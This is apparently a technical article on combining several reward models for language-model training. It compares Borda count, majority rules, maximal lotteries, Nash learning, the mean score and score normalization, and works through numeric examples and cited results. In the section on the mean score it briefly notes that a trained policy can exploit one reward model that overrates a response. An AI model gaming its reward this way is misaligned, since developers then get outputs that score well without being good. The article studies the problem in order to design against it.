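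Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which Borda count rejects the response that wins both of its majority comparisons and has the highest average value. People prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 90% of the time. The average values are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, yet b has the highest Borda score.

A Condorcet winner can never come last under Borda count, because it wins more than half of its contests against each opponent and so has a win rate above one half. By the same reasoning, a response that loses to every other by majority can never win. *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle* (Van Newenhizen, 1992) shows that, among voting rules that give fixed points for each rank, Borda count is the most likely to put a Condorcet winner first when every combination of rankings is equally likely.

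Whether passing over a Condorcet winner is a fault depends partly on what the models represent. In the five-model example, two models rank X last and none ranks Y last. If the models stand for different people, Y may be the better compromise. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that Borda count can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

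In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that the objection matters less in practice because developers usually have only one person label each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of other responses it beats. A response that beats all the others in the recorded labels gets the highest possible score, and standard training ranks it first.

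A response that wins every label may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to each of three other responses, and a different random person labels each pair. X then wins all three labels only 22% of the time. If a single person ranks the whole pool instead, the labels cannot form a cycle, but they show only that person's preferences. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities largely incidental and attribute it to limited labelling budgets.

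When the data has several labels per pair, one proposal is to take a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, and so puts a Condorcet winner first when one exists. This doesn't resolve the cycle either, since A, B and C each beat one other response and therefore tie. The ranking also depends on which responses are compared. Adding D gives A and B two wins each but leaves C with one, so C drops out of the tie.

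### When a reward model can't fit the ranking

The theorem assumes that each response can take any score, but a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward model. Its score is a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers in a fixed embedding.

They proved that such a model can rank y above x even when everyone prefers x to y. This holds for Bradley–Terry training and for a wide class of other convex losses. The same models can also fail to reproduce the majority ranking even when there is no cycle and a linear reward could reproduce it.

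The counterexample has three responses with clearly different features, plus a near-copy of each. A majority ranks the three originals in the order a, b, c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Everyone prefers the near-copy of c to c. Training must fit all the comparisons with only two weights, and the large differences between a, b and c dominate the loss. The weights that best fit those differences happen to put c above its near-copy, and the tiny gap between c and its near-copy adds too little to the loss to change the weights.

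If every model in an ensemble ranks x above y, a Borda count computed directly from their rankings also ranks x above y, because x gets more points than y from each model.

Majority-vote labels do not fully solve the problem for linear models. Ge and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only majority verdicts and must produce a linear reward sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. Their alternative builds the ranking from the top down, considering responses in order of Copeland score. It places a response only if some linear reward can produce the resulting partial ranking and respect every unanimous preference. This method satisfies both conditions, as long as a linear reward could reproduce each person's own ranking.

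Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, dropped that assumption and asked how far a reward must depart from linearity to meet the conditions. They also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which they say can be corrected. If there is only one feature and three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can rank the middle response first. With d features, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided their feature vectors are affinely independent. A reward model with hundreds of features should therefore be able to rank 16 responses to one prompt easily, but ranking the responses to thousands of prompts with the same weights is much harder.

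Their method adds a separate correction to each response's linear score and minimizes the total size of the corrections. The corrected scores must agree with every unanimous preference and every majority preference, with a gap of at least η between the two responses. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them to break it, but it never drops a unanimous preference. For m responses, the smallest possible total is at most about η · m²/4, and in some cases it is at least half of that. We can learn little from the upper bound about how useful the linear part is, because corrections alone can reach it by spacing the responses η apart.

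A correction for one response doesn't help score a new one, so a second version of the method also penalizes the linear part's mistakes. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 groups, the linear part reversed 1.4% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear model with Bradley–Terry training. For unanimous preferences alone, the rates were 0.4% and 2.2%. Both models were tested on the rankings used to fit them, so these rates don't show how well either predicts new preferences. But they suggest that the Bradley–Terry model's loss function caused most of its reversals, because other weights on the same features avoided them.

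### Recovering one true order

If the models all estimate one true reward, the best rule is the one most likely to find the truth. Condorcet assumed that the alternatives have a true order, which voters sometimes get wrong. In the usual version of his model, each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability p > 1/2, and mistakes on different pairs are independent. The most likely true order is the one that disagrees with the fewest individual pairwise votes. Choosing this order is called Kemeny's rule, and Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that it follows from Condorcet's approach.

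The response most likely to be the best isn't always first in the most likely ranking. According to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, Young concluded that the Borda winner is most likely to be best when p is close to one half. When p is close to 1, he favoured the alternative whose worst pairwise result, either its narrowest win or its heaviest defeat, is better than every other alternative's. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* objects that his analysis relies on an example and appears to be flawed.

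A direct calculation supports the claim about Borda count. Each disagreement with a possible true order multiplies that order's likelihood by q = (1 − p)/p. Adding up the likelihoods of all the orders that put a response first shows how likely that response is to be best. When p is close to one half, q is close to 1, and each order's likelihood falls almost in proportion to its number of disagreements. Disagreements about pairs of other responses average out to the same amount for every candidate, so the candidates differ only in the number of votes they lose, which is smallest for the Borda winner. When p is close to 1, q is close to zero, so the orders with the fewest disagreements dominate the sum. This favours the response at the top of Kemeny's order, which need not be the one Young named.

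For A, B and C alone, Kemeny's rule ties the rankings of R1, R2 and R3, each with four disagreements out of nine. With D added, the order A, B, D, C has six disagreements and every other order has at least seven, so Kemeny's rule chooses A, while Borda count chooses B. Adding up the likelihoods shows that B is more likely than A to be best if the models order pairs correctly less than about 72% of the time, and less likely above that.

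This calculation does not strongly support B, because D is nearly the same response. A model that overrates B will probably overrate D too, but the calculation counts its ratings of the two as independent evidence.

### Borda count over whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies Borda count to policies instead of single responses. It considers several people, or agents, who share an environment but have different reward functions. Because there are infinitely many policies, Borda scores can't be found by counting how many policies a given one beats. The paper instead represents each policy by how often it would take each action in each state, which makes it a point in a geometric space. An agent's Borda score for a policy is the share of the space's volume occupied by policies that the agent values less. The rule chooses the policy with the highest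 total score across agents.

For one prompt and three responses, the possible policies form a triangle containing every way to divide probability among A, B and C. R1 scores the responses 6, 3 and 2, which rescale to 1, 0.25 and 0. By R1's scores, always returning A beats all other policies, always returning B beats a quarter of them, and always returning C beats none. Adding up the share of policies beaten under each of the three models gives 1.8 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.4 for C. The policy with the highest total returns A about 82% of the time and C the rest.

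This version breaks the tie that ordinary Borda count leaves, because it also uses each model's ranking of mixtures, which depends on how the model's scores are spaced. Adding a constant to a model's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change that ranking.

The winning policy can be hard to find because, as a policy's reward for an agent rises, the score that agent gives it climbs faster and faster up to a certain point, then more and more slowly. If the winner lies above that point for every agent, standard convex optimization can find it. Otherwise, Alamdari and colleagues use an approximate search over rounded reward levels. They also proved that there is always a policy that beats at least 1/e (about 37%) of the policy space for every agent. Any such policy has at least that fraction of the highest possible Borda score.

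In one simulated problem, a single inspector monitored five warehouses, and each of five agents cared about a different warehouse. Borda count gave the agents nearly equal rewards, with a Gini index (a measure of inequality) of 0.02, compared with 0.44 for maximizing total reward and 0.29 for maximizing the lowest reward. The agents' reward scales differed by design, which puts rules that compare raw rewards at a disadvantage. The test therefore mainly confirms that Borda count ignores scale.

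For a language model, almost all policies in this space would write nonsense. Any sensible policy would beat nearly all of them according to every reward model, so the sensible policies' Borda scores would barely differ. Drawing the pool from the policy itself would give more useful opponents, but they would change as the policy trains.

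## Oscillation and maximal lotteries when a policy is compared with itself

A response's Borda score against a fixed pool stays the same throughout training. But developers often collect new comparisons on the output of the policy they are training, so every update changes the win rates that the next update uses.

A policy compared with its own output may never settle when the majority ranking forms a cycle. Suppose it returns A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Two of the three reward models prefer C to A, so C has the highest win rate against the policy's output, at 62%, and training makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B has the highest win rate, and once B is common enough, A does. The policy can keep cycling this way even though the reward models' rankings stay the same.

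The average win rate can't be used to detect the problem, because any policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself. The rate stays at 50% whether the responses are improving, getting worse or cycling.

### Three settings of the training loop

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this loop for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that trains a policy directly on pairwise comparisons, without a separate reward model. One round of IPO maximizes the policy's average win rate against a sampling distribution μ, minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy has a closed form:

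new policy(y) ∝ reference(y) · exp(β · win rate of y against μ)

Here β is the strength of the update, equal to one divided by the weight of the KL penalty. A larger β therefore means a bigger step, the reverse of its role in the reward-training objective above. With β at 5, if one response's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the update multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 1.65.

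When training runs for many rounds, the reference and the sampling distribution can both depend on the current policy. Three settings control the loop:

- α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the reference follows the current policy. The reference is proportional to current^α · original^(1−α), so it stays fixed at α = 0 and equals the current policy at α = 1.
- β sets the strength of each update.
- λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of on-policy samples. The sampling distribution μ gives weight λ to the current policy and 1 − λ to a fixed distribution.

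For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 70% majority. The original reference gives the three responses equal probability, and α = 0.9, β = 5 and λ = 1. If the policy starts by returning A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, the win rates against it are 50% for A, 48% for B and 52% for C. After one round, the probabilities of A, B and C are 39%, 27% and 33%. After two rounds, they are 36%, 26% and 38%, so C has overtaken A. Because B beats C, C's growing share improves B's win rate in later rounds.

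### When the policy settles and when it circles

If all three responses are equally likely, each has a win rate of 50% and the update changes nothing. A policy near this point settles there only if repeated updates shrink its deviation from the point.

Let each majority in the cycle be 1/2 + a. An update does two things to the deviation. The reference shrinks it by a factor of α. The win rates also push the policy sideways, since an excess of A raises C and lowers B without directly changing A. This push is at right angles to the deviation and aβλ/√3 times its length. By Pythagoras, each round therefore multiplies the length of the deviation by √(α² + a²β²λ²/3). Chen and colleagues proved that the uniform policy is unstable when

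α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

Even a slight imbalance then grows, and the policy spirals outward.

With a = 0.2 and α = 0.9, α² is 0.81, so the deviation grows when the second term exceeds 0.19. This requires βλ to be above √(0.19 × 3/0.04), or about 3.8. The deviation shrinks by 7% a round at βλ = 2 and grows by 7% a round at βλ = 5. Near the threshold, a full circuit takes about 14 rounds.

The same formula gives the value of βλ at which oscillation starts for other settings:

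| α | Majorities of 2/3 | Majorities of 70% | Majorities of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | any | any | any |

The first column of thresholds applies to the running example when a developer trains on the share of reward models that prefer each response. The last column applies when the developer records only which response the majority prefers, so that A counts as beating B every time. Discarding the size of the majority makes oscillation start at a third of the update strength needed in the first case. At α = 1, where the reference is always the current policy, any amount of on-policy sampling makes the uniform policy unstable.

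This proof describes only policies close to uniform. A second theorem covers every starting policy and every set of preferences, and gives a condition under which the policy always converges:

α + (βλ/2) · N < 1

N is the largest factor by which the matrix of win rates, with one half subtracted from every entry, can lengthen a vector. For a three-response cycle, N is a√3. With a = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the theorem guarantees convergence when βλ is below about 0.58. Between 0.58 and 3.8 it doesn't guarantee convergence, although policies that start close enough to uniform still return to it.

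The guarantee shrinks as the pool grows. If nothing is known about the preferences among K responses, the paper's best general bound on N is (K − 1)/2. With 16 responses and α = 0.9, βλ would have to be below 0.027, which is too cautious to be of much practical use.

Reducing α or βλ also helps a developer who wants varied answers, even when there is no cycle. Chen and colleagues proved that when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and have a clear best response, the policy concentrates on that response instead of oscillating. It puts nearly all its probability there when βλ/(1 − α) is large, and all of it in the limit when α = 1.

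### Simulations on HelpSteer

Chen and colleagues tested the update on HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset with 35,331 responses, each scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They made 7,497 sets, each with four responses to one prompt. For each pair in a set, they drew one of the five qualities at random and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in scores on that quality into a preference probability. They kept only the 118 sets whose preferences formed a cycle and the 4,924 that satisfied strong stochastic transitivity.

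The cycles came from this change of criterion between pairs. One response might beat a second on correctness, the second might beat a third on verbosity, and the third might beat the first on coherence. An ensemble with one reward model per quality would apply all five models to every pair, so the 118 cases are useful only for studying how a cycle affects training.

The researchers applied the update formula 3,000 times to each table of preferences, without training a language model. They started from equal probabilities and measured how much the probabilities varied over time. In the cyclic cases, the variation increased on average with both α and βλ. At high settings, it differed widely from case to case, so some cycles probably need stronger updates than others before they oscillate noticeably. Oscillation also appeared when the researchers estimated each preference from only five simulated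 comparisons.

They ran similar simulations for direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that also trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its policies oscillated more as β and λ increased, but α made little difference on average.

### Majority paths between policies

An older result from voting theory seems to predict something much worse than a cycle of three options. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) studied majority votes over a continuous space with more than one dimension, such as combinations of tax rates and spending levels. He proved that voters can generally move from almost any point to almost any other through a series of points, each of which beats the previous one by majority. The result requires only that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide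 locally. McKelvey noted that such a path can lead to an outcome that every voter considers worse than an available alternative.

A policy can also divide its probability among responses in any proportion, so policies form a continuous space. Suppose each reward model votes for the policy it gives the higher average score, and add an empty reply, F, that all three models score 0. Each policy below, after the first, beats the one above it by two votes to one.

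| Policy | R1 | R2 | R3 | Models that prefer it to the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 6 | 1 | 8 | |
| C 90%, F 10% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 8.1 | R2, R3 |
| B 65%, F 35% | 1.95 | 3.9 | 2.6 | R1, R2 |
| A 33%, F 67% | 1.98 | 0.33 | 2.64 | R1, R3 |

All three models score the last policy far below the first. Repeating the same three steps from there, with A, B and C scaled down in proportion, would bring the policy arbitrarily close to always returning the empty reply.

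A developer who replaces a saved policy whenever most reward models give the new one a higher average is running this kind of vote. If the developer compares each new policy only with its predecessor, the averages could eventually fall on every reward model. Comparing each new policy with the original as well would reveal the fall, since in this example the original has a higher average on all three reward models.

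Finding no cycle among the responses does not rule this out. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives examples in which majority voting produces no cycle among the original options but produces one when voters can also choose random mixtures of them.

The theorem proves that such a path exists, but following it requires someone to propose the right policies in the right order, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training will wander in this way. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that moving the outcomes of such votes towards the centre of the voters' preferences is much easier than moving them away from it, so plausible sequences of proposals will probably end near the centre.

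IPO also compares individual responses instead of average scores. All three models score A above F, so F's win rate can't exceed A's, whatever the policy currently returns. If training starts from the original reference policy, the ratio of F to A can't rise above its starting value. The policy may circle among A, B and C, but it won't drift towards F, the empty reply.

### Maximal lotteries

A policy can also settle on a mixture of the responses in a cycle. One way to choose the mixture is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later studied. This method treats the majority votes as a game.

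Let the margin of x over y be the share of models that prefer x minus the share that prefer y. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the second player's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Players may randomize. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy, a probability distribution p such that

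average margin of p over q ≥ 0, for every distribution q

The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and the minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such distribution exists. Linear programming can find one.

In the running example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a margin of 1/3. A, B and C also each beat E by 1/3. Write a, b, c and e for the probabilities in the lottery. To avoid losing to an opponent who always plays A, B or C, the lottery needs

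- against A: c − b − e ≥ 0
- against B: a − c − e ≥ 0
- against C: b − a − e ≥ 0

Adding the three lines gives −3e ≥ 0, so e must be zero. The lines then require c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so a, b and c are equal. The maximal lottery therefore returns A, B and C a third of the time each and never returns E. In a three-response cycle, this even mixture is also the point that Chen and colleagues' unstable policies spiral away from.

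Adding D, the slightly worse copy of B, made B the Borda winner but doesn't change the lottery. D does no better than B against any opponent and loses to B, so an equilibrium strategy never plays it. According to *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), exact copies of a response split its probability and leave the probabilities of all other responses unchanged. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always returns it.

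The lottery's protection against E depends on a majority of the models ranking E correctly. If R2 had the same fault as R1 and also ranked E first, E would beat A, B and C by two votes to one. E would then be the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery would always select it.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed a way to train a language model towards such an equilibrium. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. A reward ensemble can fill this role without extra training, by reporting the share of its members that prefer the first response. Nash learning then looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

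maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

A margin is twice the preference probability minus one, so this is the same game. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the game's solution is the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

As the KL penalty weakens, a policy trained on a fixed score concentrates on the highest-scoring response, while a Nash policy for the running example approaches the one-third mixture.

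In a three-response cycle, training is always unstable if the policy is repeatedly updated against its own current output with no pull towards a fixed reference (α = 1 and λ = 1 in Chen and colleagues' terms). The average of all the policies produced during training can still converge to the equilibrium. However, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that using this average would mean storing and running every past version of the language model, so the final policy itself needs to converge.

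Munos and colleagues achieve this with Nash-MD, which draws the opponent's responses from a mixture of the current and initial policies. Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty, so the resulting policy is somewhat closer to the initial policy than a maximal lottery would be.

Zhou and colleagues' method instead takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates for the real update. This corrects for the opponent's next move. In the cycle with 70% majorities and β = 5, an ordinary update with α = λ = 1 multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by about 1.15 each round. The trial step reduces this factor to about 0.88, so the policy spirals toward the equilibrium.

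Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population with three equally common rankings of red, green and blue that formed a cycle. Reinforcement learning on an ordinary reward model produced a policy that always named one colour, green. A policy trained by self-play named each colour about 33% of the time. Zhou and colleagues list this self-play method among those proved to converge only on average, so its final policy can evidently work without a guarantee of convergence. But a game with three one-word answers is far easier to solve than one with a real chatbot's long responses.

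### Arguments for and against randomizing

A policy that always returns the same response from the cycle loses to another policy most of the time. For example, one that always returns A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always returns C. The maximal lottery does not lose on average to any policy. If the reward models represent different people, the lottery also gives each person their favourite among A, B and C a third of the time.

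Munos and colleagues argue that the lottery responds more smoothly than standard reward training to changes in the population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. Standard reward training picks one response and switches to another when one group goes from slightly smaller to slightly larger than the others, while the lottery's probabilities all stay close to a third.

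The argument is weaker if the models all estimate one true reward. One of the responses is then the best, or tied for best. The lottery avoids always returning the worst one, but its expected reward is only the average of the three responses' rewards.

A common objection is that the lottery ignores how strongly each model prefers one response to another. R2 scores B five points above A, and R1 scores B only one point above C, yet each preference counts as one vote. Averaging the models' Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of their votes would partly account for these differences, giving average probabilities of 65% for A over B, 56% for B over C and 54% for C over A.

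In a three-response cycle, each response's probability in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. These averages therefore give A 25%, B 17% and C 58%. E still gets nothing, because its score of 20 from R1 can't count for more than one full vote. As with Borda count, this limit also hides real extreme preferences.

The same formula can make a response less likely when it gains support. Suppose each majority in the cycle is 60%, so the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. If some people who rank B just above A swap the two, raising A's majority over B to 70%, A's probability falls to 25% and C's rises to 50%. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list this failure, called non-monotonicity, among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries.

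They also object that a maximal lottery doesn't divide probability in proportion to support. It randomizes within cycles, but with only two responses it always returns the one that more people prefer. If 50.1% prefer one response, the other gets no probability, and a tiny shift in opinion can reverse this.

An example from Khalaf and colleagues shows that a maximal lottery can also change abruptly when a small shift in the population breaks a cycle. They use lotteries to choose among three language models for a population of English and Spanish speakers. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If 49% of users are English speakers, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5%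 each. At 51%, model 1 becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery with the best worst-case win rate across groups instead. On votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse on prompts in some languages than in others. Their robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a better win rate in its worst language group. Applying this method to a reward ensemble would require knowing which models represent which group.

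A deployed system may also need to answer consistently. Two people who ask the same chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit should be told the same rules, and a company may have to explain why its system answered as it did. A developer could draw from the lottery once and reuse the result, but users would get one response from the cycle that is no better justified than the other two. Randomizing is easier to defend where variety does no harm, as with jokes or gift suggestions.

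### How much average utility each rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how well off people are on average under each rule, which the results above don't show. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, where the score gap is s times the difference in utility. The larger s is, the more reliably users pick the response they value more. A user who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 73% of the time at s = 1 and 99.3% of the time at s = 5. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 4 can deliver as little as a quarter of the highest achievable average utility.

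With unlimited data and no KL limit, the distortion of maximal lotteries is exactly

D = (s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is about s/2 for large s. If each user provides only one comparison, no rule can guarantee less. For Borda count, and so for standard reward training, the researchers proved that distortion is at most D². They also found cases where it is at least about s when s is large, or twice the lottery's. These bounds give the following guaranteed shares of the best average utility:

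| s | Maximal lottery | Borda count (proven minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

Borda's true guarantee may be higher than the last column, since the gap between s and s² is still open.

The proof for lotteries bounds the Bradley–Terry curve above and below with two straight lines, so that averaging over users turns a statement about win rates into one about average utilities. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. The upper bound on that win rate then implies that the lottery's average utility is at least 1/D of the best. Borda count compares its winner with the best response only through their results against the pool. Its proof therefore uses the bounds twice, and the factor D enters twice.

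Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons record strong preferences poorly. In the researchers' worst case, a small minority values one response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at a tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so the data don't show which response the minority values so highly.

A KL limit widens the gap between the methods. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning keeps the same bound D relative to the best policy within the limit. The distortion of standard reward training, however, can grow exponentially in s. In their example, most comparisons involve a response c that the starting policy almost never produces. The reward model learns how a and b fare against c and ranks b above a, although a has far higher average utility. The KL limit prevents the policy from moving to c, so it moves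 to b instead. If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of reward training can be unbounded even for a fixed s.

The exponential loss occurs only when the comparison data differs greatly from the starting policy's output. Collecting comparisons on the policy's own responses would remove that mismatch, at least in the first round. In that case, the only known bound on how much standard reward training can lose is the lower bound of about s.

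These guarantees also assume that users choose with some randomness. If each reward model casts a definite vote, the models behave like users with an unlimited s, and the guarantee for maximal lotteries falls to zero. Averaging the models' Bradley–Terry probabilities would bring an ensemble closer to the assumption, but the guarantee would still depend on how well those probabilities match people's choices.

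## Mean score: choosing by average reward

A maximal lottery counts each reward model's preference between two responses as one vote. The mean rule uses the size of the preference as well. It gives each response the average of its rewards,

mean(y) = (r₁(y) + … + r_m(y)) / m

and picks the response with the highest average. In the running example A wins with 5.0, against 4.67 for C and 4.33 for B. Like Borda count, the rule can't produce a cycle. Here it overrules the two models that prefer C to A. R2 prefers C by 2 points and R3 by 1, but R1 prefers A by 4.

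The mean also compares two responses using only their own scores. Adding D, the worse copy of B that made B the Borda winner, doesn't change the winner here, because D's average of 3.67 is too low to win and the other averages stay the same.

### What A's win depends on

Adding a constant to all of a model's scores on a prompt doesn't affect the result. If R1's scores were all 100 higher, every average would rise by 33.3 and A would still lead by the same margin.

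Rescaling a model's scores can change the winner. Doubling R2's scores makes B win with a mean of 6.33, ahead of C with 5.67 and A with 5.33. Any multiplier above 1.4 makes B win, although R2's ranking stays the same. If the models represent groups of people, a group can therefore gain influence by exaggerating its scores.

A single extreme score can also decide the result. E gets 20 from R1 and 0 from the other two models, which rank it last, but its average of 6.67 still beats A's. E would win with any R1 score above 15. Coste and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't stop a policy from exploiting one model that overestimates a response, even when the other models are accurate.

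This does more harm under stronger optimization pressure. With β at 1, training on the mean multiplies E's probability relative to A's by about 5, so a response that the starting policy wrote once in a thousand tries remains rare. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 17 million, and the trained policy almost always writes E.

### The mean as an expected reward

The best argument for the mean applies when the models all estimate one true reward. If a developer thinks each model is equally likely to be right and all of them use the same scale, a response's average score is its expected reward. A policy's expected reward is the average over the responses it writes, so no policy can do better than always returning the response with the highest mean. On this view, A is the best choice, and the cycle arises because majority ranking ignores the sizes of the gaps between scores.

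Averaging also reduces noise. If the models' errors are independent and equally large, the average of m models has a typical error 1/√m as large as a single model's. However, averaging does not remove errors that the models share.

The models must be equally credible on the response being scored, not just overall. R1 scores A, B and C between 2 and 6, so a 20 from R1 that neither of the other models supports looks more like a fault than a one-in-three chance of an excellent answer. Search makes this worse because it selects for responses that some model scores too high. The median would resist the fault, giving A 6, B 4, C 3 and E 0, but it depends on the offsets. The variance penalty keeps the mean and subtracts an amount based on how much the models disagree.

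The result also depends on whether a developer averages scores or probabilities. A Bradley–Terry score is a log-odds, and averaging the scores implies that 84% of people would prefer E to A. Averaging the three models' predicted probabilities gives 42%, because R1's probability cannot exceed 1, however large its score.

When the models represent different people or criteria, the argument's main premise no longer holds, because there is no single reward for the average to estimate. The developer then has to choose a common scale.

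### The same problem in moral uncertainty

Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem. Someone unsure which moral theory is true could score each option under every theory and average the scores, weighting each theory by their credence (degree of belief) in it. But the theories have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets undue weight.

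An example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) works much like E. In it, a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and puts the rest of their credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, the person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

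Their remedy is "equal say", the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They give two arguments that this requires giving every theory's scores the same variance.

The geometric argument treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence, so a theory's distance from the nearest such point measures its influence. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores. Other distance measures lead to other normalization rules, including one that equalizes the range between the best and worst scores.

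The voting argument concerns how much a slight rise in a theory's credence improves the decision by that theory's own standard. If nothing is known in advance about what the other credences will be, equalizing the variances is the only normalization that makes this improvement the same for every theory. If we count only how often the extra credence changes the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument supports equalizing the average gap between two options instead.

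Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also argue against equalizing ranges. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. With equal ranges, the gap between telling a forbidden lie and not telling it would be as large as the gap between those two extremes. Even with 1% credence in the first theory, she couldn't lie to a murderer to save her family. An ensemble that combines a pass/fail safety check with a finely graded quality score has the same problem, because failing the check covers the whole range while most differences in quality cover only a small part of it.

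One objection to giving theories equal say is that more really is at stake according to some theories than others, and a theory can't be treated unfairly. Equal say is easier to defend when the reward models represent people, who can be treated unfairly. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say tells us anything about how theories truly compare. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by one of their collaborators, calls the search for a principled normalization a failure in a certain sense.

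### Four ways to fix the scale

A developer can standardize each model's scores, using their mean and standard deviation (SD) over some set of responses:

z(y) = (r(y) − mean of r) / SD of r

Rescaling to a range uses the lowest and highest scores in the set:

(r(y) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Calibration multiplies each model's scores by a constant a, chosen so that the predicted probabilities

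1 / (1 + exp(−a · (r(y) − r(y′))))

fit one shared set of human choices as well as possible. This suits models that estimate one reward, because a point then has the same meaning in each. But it does little about E unless the calibration data contains responses like E. If a is close to 1 for all three models, E still wins.

A developer can also bound each score before adding it, for example by clipping z between −δ and δ or by applying the log-sigmoid function described below.

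The set of responses used to compute the statistics matters as much as the formula. In this table, "pool" means the statistics come from whichever responses are being compared, and "fixed" means they come from A, B and C and stay the same when E is added.

| Rule | Winner among A, B, C | Winner with E added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | A | E |
| Standardized, pool | A | B |
| Range, pool | A | B and C tie |
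| Standardized, fixed | A | E |
| Standardized, fixed, clipped at 3 | A | A |
| Log-sigmoid, fixed | C | C |

Standardizing scores within the pool stops E from winning, but adding E still changes the winner from A to B. E raises the SD of R1's scores from 1.7 to 7.2, which shrinks the standardized gap between R1's scores for A and B to about a quarter of its previous size.

This protection also doesn't last as the pool grows. In a pool of n responses, no z-score can exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.7 for four responses but 31.6 for a thousand. If the pool contained ten copies each of A, B and C alongside one E, E would win. Rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 is safer here. E totals 1, because R1 gives it 1 and the other models give it 0. The response R2 scores highest totals at least 1, so E can at best tie.

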